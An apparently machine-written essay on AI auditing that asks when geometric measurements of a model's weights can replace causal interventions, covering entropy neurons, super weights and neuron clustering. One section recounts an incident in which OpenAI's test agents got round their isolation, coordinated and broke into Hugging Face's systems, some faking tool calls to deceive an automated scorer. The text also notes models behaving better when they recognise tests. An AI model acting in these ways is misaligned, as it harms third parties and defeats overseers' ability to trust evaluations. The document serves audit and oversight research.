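# When the static geometry of a model can stand in for interventions in an audit

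## Two kinds of evidence about a model, and what auditors are allowed to see

In an AI audit, people from outside the company that built an AI model examine the model, and often the company too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Some of that information is in the model's weights and activations. The weights are the numbers set during training, many billions of them in a large model. The activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer.

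An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can measure their static geometry without changing the model's computation. These measurements include the lengths of vectors, the angles between them, the clusters they form, and the singular values of matrices. The auditor can also intervene by deliberately changing the activations or weights and observing how the output changes. Measuring static geometry takes little compute, and some agreements allow outsiders to do nothing else. Interventions test cause and effect. Whether a measurement can replace an intervention depends on how the model is built, what the measurement leaves out, and what the auditor wants to claim.

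### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because components read from the stream and write to it by addition, they are naturally described by directions, which are unit vectors in the space of activations. Researchers often treat a direction as representing a concept, such as "this text is in French".

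Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head turns the stream at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at an earlier position sets how much of the earlier value the head copies forward. An output matrix writes the copied material into the stream.

The other half of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of neurons applied to each position separately. Each neuron has an input weight vector w_in, a bias b and an output weight vector w_out. When the stream holds the vector h, the neuron adds ReLU(w_in·h + b) times w_out to it, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many current models use a smoother function than ReLU, or multiply its result by a second dot product with h, but each neuron still reads from the stream along one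 or two fixed directions and writes to it along one.

The model computes a final vector λ(x) from prompt x. The unembedding, which comes after the last layer, holds one vector γ(y) for every token y in the vocabulary. The dot product λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's score, or logit. A step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with the probability of y as the next token proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

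### Measurements and interventions

| Operation | Formula | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²) | How long a weight vector or activation is |
| Cosine similarity | cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) | Whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths |
| Clustering (k-means) | Choose groups that minimise the sum of ‖x − μ‖², with μ the mean of x's group | Which neurons or activations resemble one another |
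| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, largest σ first | Which input directions v a matrix amplifies most, and to which output directions u it sends them |
| Ablation | a ← 0 or a ← average of a; for a unit direction r, h ← h − (h·r)r | Whether the output depends on a component or direction |
| Patching | a(x) ← a(x′), copied from a run on another prompt x′ | Whether a difference between two prompts passes through this place |
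| Steering | h ← h + αr, with α positive or negative | Whether a push along r changes the behaviour |

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained tools that count as measurement, because they need only recorded activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off an activation h, usually by checking whether w·h + b is above zero. The auditor fits w and b on labelled examples. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Both tools also supply directions that someone with more access could ablate or steer.

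### Why measurements on the weights can mislead

Given a prompt, a model's weights determine every activation and the probability of every next token, but measurements of the weights can still mislead an auditor.

Static measurements can fail to predict the effect of an intervention partly because they are summaries. A cosine reduces two vectors of several thousand numbers to one number and discards the rest. Suppose a neuron has the longest output vector in its layer, but a large negative bias keeps it inactive on every prompt that users send. A ranking by norm would put this neuron first, even though removing it would not affect the model's output on those prompts. The auditor could discover that the neuron is inactive by working out what it receives from the layers below on real prompts, but that amounts to running the model.

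Some measurements have the worse defect of changing while the network's function stays the same. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input weights (0.6, 0.8), no bias and an output vector of length 2. When the stream holds (1, 2), the neuron computes 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and writes a vector of length 4.4. Suppose we then multiply the input weights by 10 and divide the output weights by 10. The neuron now computes 22 and its output vector has length 0.2, so it writes the same vector as before. This holds for every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). (If the neuron has a bias, we must multiply that by 10 as well.) The two networks behave identically on every prompt, but the output norm is ten times smaller in the second. The product of the input and output norms is still 2, and the cosine between the input and output vectors is also unchanged, so this rescaling would not mislead an auditor who relies on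 those measurements. With smoother activation functions, the rescaling is no longer exact. In models that multiply the activation by a second reading of the stream, however, it is exact when applied to the weights of that second reading instead of the weights that feed the activation function.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If some change to the parameters preserves the model's function but alters a measurement, then the measurement describes the parameters and not the function. Their main example is attention, where the function depends on queries and keys only through their dot products. In ordinary attention, multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix Λ and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves every dot product unchanged, but can drastically change the angles between keys. (The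 position encodings in many current models restrict the choice of Λ but still leave some freedom.) KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity with other keys, and Yao and colleagues point out that it can therefore discard different tokens for two sets of weights with identical behaviour. Changing the query and key matrices in this way does not affect the residual stream, so this objection does not apply to a cosine between two directions there.

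They also sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them the same. The rank and span of a set of vectors stay the same under any invertible linear change. Cosines stay the same under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not under stretching in one direction. Norms and distances also change under uniform rescaling.

One might reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and the auditor is examining exactly that set. Yao and colleagues grant this, but ask anyone who generalises from the geometry to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs. The reply is stronger in an audit than in research because an audit usually concerns one specific model. However, it only helps an auditor who has calibrated the measurement on that model. It does not justify using a cut-off such as "output norm above 2" taken from another network, and a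 developer could make a neuron look unimportant by rescaling it before handing over the weights.

### Angles depend on the choice of inner product

Computing a cosine requires an inner product, a rule that combines two vectors into one number. The usual choice, the Euclidean inner product, multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that the training objective gives no reason to prefer the Euclidean inner product at the final layer.

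Suppose we replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector, and multiply every final vector λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A. The two matrices cancel in the dot products, and β adds the same amount to every token's logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so its value is the same for every choice of A and β.

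Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the step from "king" to "queen" in the unembedding is (1, 0) and the step from "king" to the French "roi" is (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, so an auditor might report that the model represents gender and language separately. If A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), the cosine becomes 0.71. A final vector of (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), and its dot products with the two steps are still 2 and 3.

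Park and colleagues respond by looking for an inner product that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable when each can vary without the other, as language and gender can. They estimate this "causal inner product" from the unembedding matrix. Each concept has one vector for measurement, used as a probe, and another for intervention, added to the activations to steer the model. The two vectors generally differ, and they coincide only under the causal inner product. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction at any layer. A change of coordinates A turns a steering vector v into Av, but a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Because both vectors are stored as lists of the same length, it is easy to mistake a good probe for a ready-made steering vector.

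It is less clear how much the ambiguity matters in trained models. A standard transformer has no free matrix between its last normalisation step and its unembedding, so inserting an arbitrary A into a finished model would change its architecture. The argument concerns only what the objective determines, and training may determine more. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) accept that the objective leaves the Euclidean inner product undetermined, but they show in a simplified model of next-token prediction that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can make independent concepts almost perpendicular under that inner product.

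Perpendicularity is weak evidence. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular patterns in this line of work appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. This is partly because of high dimension, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. A cosine of 0.9 is much less likely to occur by chance, though activations that share a large common component can produce one.

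### What an auditor can reach

These doubts matter only when an auditor can't settle them by experiment. Anyone who can freely run a model's weights can also intervene, since adding a vector to the residual stream of an open model takes a few lines of code. When an outsider can measure but not intervene, the reason is a contract, a security rule or a shortage of computing power. Read access is permission to record a model's internals, and write access is permission to change them and rerun the model.

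| What the auditor has | Static geometry | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | None | None; the auditor can only vary the prompt |
| Logged activations | Angles, clusters, probes and SAEs, on the prompts somebody recorded | None |
| Weights to inspect but not run | Norms, cosines, clusters and SVD of the weights; differences between two versions | None |
| A steerable endpoint, run by the developer | Whatever activations it also returns | Steering, with the directions and strengths the developer permits |

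Published taxonomies divide access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access, which lets evaluators observe activations, and white-box access, which lets them view and change internal states. This is close to the split between reading and writing, but it also counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, even though fine-tuning changes the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to deployment logs, prompts and records of tool use, without any model internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments that vary how many hidden layers an auditor sees. Its access levels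 run from outputs through logits to hidden layers, and all of them are read access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean access to activations or only to logs, so it would be clearer if it listed the permitted operations.

Logged activations also exist only if someone decided in advance to keep them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely store them, so after an incident there may be none to give auditors.

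Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. According to Charnock and colleagues, access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, possibly as far as its weights, and every arrangement for outsiders takes staff time. They think technical and legal safeguards, such as an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, can probably manage both problems. Auditors can also be short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week.

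A short audit window limits interventions most. One run of the model on a prompt yields every activation, but ablating neurons one by one takes a separate run for each. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so a complete sweep would take about 352,000 runs per prompt. Even an auditor with full write access needs a quick way to decide what to test first.

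People disagree about whether outsiders should have write access. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to phrases in the European code, equating grey-box access with substantial information to "the state of the art" and white-box access to one of the "more innovative" methods. On that reading, a developer could meet the state of the art without letting an outsider change any activation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published with the auditing group AVERI in May 2026, calls for more access than that. Apollo runs safety evaluations for the leading developers, so it has a stake in the answer. It is concerned that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them, which makes their outputs poor evidence.

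Apollo Research says the minimum access for every evaluator should include intermediate activations and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It makes access to steerable endpoints, which let evaluators change activations directly, depend on the developer's own practice. If a developer steers its model during safety tests to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, it should offer outside evaluators equivalent access.

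*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a technical way around the standoff. Its "glass-box" design would run the model on hardware that keeps the computation confidential. The auditor would use a standard interface that exposes analytical signals but not the raw parameters, and a controlled exit channel would limit how much information could leave. The confidential hardware is ready for production, but the evaluation interface still has to be built and tested. The signals would give the auditor read access. The auditor could also intervene on the model only if the finished interface included operations for doing so.

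For now, as Brundage and colleagues observe, access to non-public information usually rests on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### The Hugging Face investigation

One set of terms for auditors' access is public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The main account from outside OpenAI is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical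 Report* also mentions outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, who helped validate key findings.

The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. It also raised their usage limits, gave them roughly $400,000 in credits for one of its public models to use in the analysis, and let them question nine of its researchers. OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from their report, but they write that no redaction mattered to their conclusions except where noted. They could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.

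The developer cooperated and the body of evidence was very large, but almost all of it was outputs. Some of the record was also unreliable, since at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked while testing ways to deceive an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues could use the written reasoning to describe what the agents said they were trying to achieve. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and it is hard to see how the investigators could have answered that without rerunning the model under changed conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that independent investigators need to run every model involved themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour.

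### Four claims an audit may make

How much an auditor loses without write access depends on the claim being made. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that interpretability papers often describe correlations in causal language. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs: what goes along with what, what happens if one changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

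The weakest claim an audit can make is that information is present in the model. Read access is enough to establish this, for example by showing that a probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse a request, even on examples the probe was not fitted to. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. An earlier layer might send one signal to the place the auditor probed and a separate signal to the output, in which case erasing the first would leave refusals unchanged.

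A component matters if changing it would change the output, so the direct test is to change it. To measure the size of the effect, the auditor must also choose the prompts, the measure of the output, and whether the ablation sets the component to zero or to its average, since the two can give different numbers. If a test on refusal succeeds, Joshi and colleagues would let the auditor conclude that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the auditor has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals). The intervention itself can also be flawed, for instance by pushing activations into states that never occur in normal use.

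Joshi and colleagues consider claims about a single past case largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for neural networks in one respect. An auditor with write access can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The auditor still can't easily tell whether the edit changed only the intended concept.

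A claim about the algorithm, meaning which steps the model goes through and what each step passes to the next, is the hardest to support. Several algorithms can produce the same clusters and angles, and may even respond alike to the same ablation. Joshi and colleagues compare them to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. To identify the algorithm, an auditor has to find an intervention that would produce different outputs under the candidate algorithms, and have the access to run it.

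## Neurons picked out by the size and direction of their weights

GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a few neurons in its last layer whose output vectors are unusually long but point in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. There is no later layer to use these vectors either. This is puzzling because weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, should have shrunk them. A vector stays long only if its length keeps improving the model's predictions.

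Katz and Belinkov described these neurons in 2023 and suggested that they add a constant to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggested in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that the neurons regulate the model's confidence. Both explanations fit the weights, but they predict different results when someone changes a neuron's activation.

Gurnee and colleagues ranked the neurons of a medium-sized GPT-2 by weight norm, expecting weight decay to leave only useful neurons with large weights. Most of the top neurons just fired on the token that marks the beginning of a text. The fifteenth, which they called an entropy neuron, had less effect on the differences between token scores than any other neuron in the model. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when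 one token gets all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

### How a neuron can change confidence without favouring a token

The proposed mechanism depends on the normalisation step between the last layer and the unembedding. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the stream's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies fixed learned weights. Llama models skip the subtraction. Either way, the output vector has roughly the same length whatever the length of the input, so lengthening the input in one direction shrinks the output in all the others.

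Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3, and the rest is zero. A neuron then adds a vector of length 4 in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The stream's length rises to √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after normalisation the part that affects the logits is 3/5 as long as it would have been, and every logit is multiplied by 0.6. If the top two tokens' logits differed by 4, they now differ by 2.4. In a vocabulary of just those two tokens, the top token would stay the same, but its probability would fall from 98.2% to 91.7% and the entropy would roughly triple, from 0.09 to 0.29 nats.

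If earlier layers had already written −4 in the ignored direction, the same neuron would instead cancel it, shorten the stream and make the model more confident. An auditor can't tell from the neuron's weights alone which effect it will have.

To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the entropy neuron's activation at a series of values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As they raised the entropy neuron's activation, the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely moved. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output vector had a cosine of −0.886 with the entropy neuron's, had the opposite effect. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. They also warned that forcing a neuron to chosen values doesn't show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text.

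### Finding the neurons and testing the route

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, took up that question. To find candidates, they used a measure called LogitVar:

LogitVar(w_out) = variance over all tokens y of γ(y)·w_out / (‖γ(y)‖ ‖w_out‖)

LogitVar is the variance of the cosines between a neuron's output vector and the vocabulary's unembedding vectors. It uses the variance because softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit. Six of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small were chosen for their low LogitVar and high norm.

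Stolfo and colleagues then found that those six neurons write almost exclusively into what they call an effective null space of GPT-2 Small's unembedding. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding gives 768 singular values, which drop almost to zero at around the 755th, and the directions with the smallest values form this space. The second measure, ρ, is the length of the output vector's projection onto the 12 directions with the smallest singular values, divided by the vector's full length. It runs from 0 to 1, and a random direction would score about √(12/768), or 0.125. Both measures depend only on the direction of the output vector, so rescaling that vector does not affect them.

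Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron by replacing its activation with the average over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the neuron's total effect as the average absolute change in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

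The result also counts against the constant-bias explanation, because replacing a neuron's activation with its average would change nothing if the neuron only added a constant.

Across the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect passing through normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, where they used the 40 weakest directions. Ablating the neurons in Llama 2 7B changed the entropy but had little effect on the top-ranked token. They report broadly consistent results for GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

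So geometry predicted both that these neurons matter and how they act. This was possible because only one normalisation and one matrix lie between a last-layer neuron and the output, and the auditor can write down both. A neuron in the middle of the network also feeds later layers, any of which may use a direction that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. Even in the last layer, the result depends on what the auditor measures. The usual shortcut, multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes, would have ranked the entropy neurons near the bottom.

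### What the weights did not predict

Stolfo and colleagues also fed GPT-2 Small 100-token passages repeated twice, since a model can predict the second copy with great confidence. During that copy, they stopped each entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first. This cut the entropy by up to 70% for one neuron, so that neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. For two others, it slightly raised the entropy. All three neurons had met the selection rule, which gave no indication that their effects would differ in sign.

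The neuron with the large effect seems to hedge the model's predictions. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron activates and reduces the error. The neuron's activation depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads together, the neuron's activation on repeated text fell almost to its level on the first copy. These findings required interventions on the heads as well as on the neuron.

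One neuron in Pythia 410M moves the model's prediction towards the overall token frequencies in the training text when it fires, even though its output vector points against common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so making them less likely brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies. An auditor who relied on the sign of the dot product would have concluded that the neuron moves the prediction away from those frequencies.

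Confidence can also leave a clear trace in the activations that has little effect on the output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped a chat model's activations at layer 21 by the entropy of its next prediction. The group averages lay along a curve in order of entropy. Steering the model towards any point on the curve barely changed the output entropy.

### Replications, and the loss of the norm criterion

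In newer models, the pattern holds for the direction of the weights but not for their size. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in five models and found that in Llama-3-8B the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ have *smaller* norms than the rest. They dropped norm as a criterion. An auditor who applied the GPT-2 criteria, which include high norm, would have missed these neurons.

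They ablated neurons to test for an effect on behaviour. They gave each model a false statement followed by its own opening words, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether it copied the statement, answered from its training or did neither. In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they set 12 neurons, about 0.15% of the neurons in the last layer, to their average activations. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of 12.

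The entropy neurons had a larger effect on the type of answer than about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, and a larger effect than 91% to 92.5% of them in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Even so, only 2.5% of Phi-1.5's answers that had been neither copied nor remembered became copies, against 0.3% for the random sets. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of such answers did. Among Phi-1.5's remembered answers, only 0.4% became copies, against 0.2% for the random sets. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The direction of the changes supports this, but the changes are too small to treat these neurons as what decides whether a model answers from memory or from context.

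### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues were mainly looking for universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs in models trained from different random starting points. They ran five versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one version, found the best-correlated neuron in each of the others. They counted a neuron as universal if the average of these correlations was more than 0.5 above a baseline made by randomly mixing the other models' neurons. Only about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4.2% of those in GPT-2 Small were universal. These neurons usually had large weight norms and strongly negative biases, so they fired rarely.

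Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, zeroed the roughly 5% of neurons that were universal in GPT-2 Small. This shifted the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They also report that zeroing all the other neurons changed little, which is hard to believe because inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Nandan and colleagues didn't compare universal neurons with other neurons of the same norm, so their experiment can't show whether norm alone would have picked equally important ones. Few auditors could use universality, since it requires several copies of the model trained from scratch.

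All of this assumes that single neurons are worth studying, which many researchers had come to doubt because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If both papers are right, an auditor can often start from the neurons without first training an SAE. The auditor would still have many neurons to read, since the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 per token by inneratom-ai's measure.

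### Super weights

The case for size as a sign of importance is even weaker for individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter, which they called a super weight, can destroy a model's ability to write text. Removing it raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, by three orders of magnitude.

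Super weights can be found by running the model once and looking for spikes in the activations around each MLP's output matrix. Entry i of that matrix's output is the sum over j of W_ij·a_j, where a_j is the activation of neuron j. If one output entry and one neuron's activation are both far larger than the rest, the weight W_ij that connects them is the candidate. This search only reads activations, and a separate step, setting the candidate to zero, shows that the weight matters.

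In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the zeroing in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published. In five others, they zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices. Guessing scores about 25% on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Chosen by | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
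|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Activation spike | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Activation spike | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Activation spike | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Activation spike | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Activation spike | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
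| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Size | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The experiment shows that a very large weight can be harmless. The largest weights in the Qwen model reach 1.20, against 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and the Qwen model loses nothing without them. Subramanian and colleagues take the result as evidence that not every model depends on super weights, but it can't show that, because they never ran the spike search on the five unaffected models, which may have super weights that the size ranking missed.

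Like a long output vector, a large weight has no effect while its neuron is inactive. Still, the same nine positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 random text samples. But the pruning test zeroed only two weights in that model, so it doesn't show that all nine matter.

Size is a better guide to which weights to discard in bulk. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Llama-2-13B raises its perplexity from 4.57 to 6.37, according to *AWP* (2025), a paper on model compression. Removing half from the smaller Llama-2-7B raises its perplexity from 5.12 to 14.89, and removing 60% raises it to about 4,000. Methods that also use recorded activations do significantly better. One of them, Wanda, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input.

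Even a weight that passes the ablation test may be a poor place to change a model. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only 4,096 super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning the same number of random positions in the same matrices raised the score to 64.2%, though they ran that control only once.

The directions of the weights may be more informative than their sizes. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) approximate parts of a model with matrices and compute the input direction that each matrix amplifies most. They report that this direction predicts where the norm of the residual stream rises sharply. An auditor could use it to decide where to look for spikes, but to find out whether the model depends on a particular weight behind a spike, the auditor still has to zero that weight and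 run the model again.

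## Clusters of connected neurons, tested by removing them

Many computations in a network use several neurons, so an auditor who ranks neurons one at a time can miss them. The auditor could instead look for groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. The auditor can find such groups from the weights alone, but has to remove a group to learn whether it matters.

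### From weights to clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) represents image classifiers as graphs. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is weighted by the absolute value of the network weight that joins them. In a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, the nodes are the channels that the filters produce. The graph leaves out biases, the signs of the weights and the data.

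To score a division of the graph into groups X₁ to X_k, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total edge weight at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the group. A low n-cut means most of the connection strength stays inside the groups.

Suppose inputs a and b feed hidden neurons c and d. The weights are 3 from a to c, 3 from b to d, 1 from a to d and −1 from b to c, so each neuron's edges add up to 4 in absolute value. If we group a with c and b with d, each group has a volume of 8 and edges of total weight 2 leaving it, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping a with d and b with c gives 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses between groups, which is a quarter for the better grouping.

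A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an approximate method for finding a good one. If A is the table of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge weight, the algorithm computes D⁻¹(D − A) and takes the k eigenvectors (vectors that the matrix only rescales) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron's entries in these eigenvectors are its k coordinates, which k-means uses to group the neurons. In the example, the first eigenvector is the same for all four neurons, and the second is 1 for a and c and −1 for b and d, so the algorithm groups a with c and b with d, which is the better division.

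The rescaling of a ReLU neuron that leaves a network's behaviour unchanged does alter these edges, and so can alter the clusters.

### Trained networks against their own shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with untrained ones and with 50 copies of itself with the weights in each layer randomly shuffled. The second comparison matters because a few large weights among many small ones can produce a low n-cut wherever they fall. In the four-neuron example, there are six ways to arrange two 3s and two 1s. Two allow an n-cut of 0.5, and for the other four the lowest possible is about 1.07, so a score of 0.5 is weak evidence of structure in such a small network.

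The researchers trained five networks under each condition and divided each network into 12 clusters. The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers trained VGG, a larger convolutional network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Some training runs used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or an L1 penalty on the total size of the weights. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

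| Network and training | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no penalty or pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN on MNIST, dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, pruning only | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

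Untrained MLPs scored between 10.2 and 10.4. MLPs trained with an L1 penalty scored lower, which indicates more clustering, but their shuffled copies scored much lower still. The penalty had spread the weights unevenly, and training had arranged them in a less clustered way than chance would.

Each of six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, beat at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Some margins were small. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.13, while its copies averaged 4.19.

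Clustering seems to come with learning, whatever the network learns. MLPs trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels failed to learn the labels, and their n-cuts were no lower than those of their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and their n-cuts were lower than their copies' by about as much as in networks trained on real digits. Memorising noise does not seem to involve nameable sub-tasks, so a low n-cut is poor evidence that clusters perform them.

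### Removing a cluster

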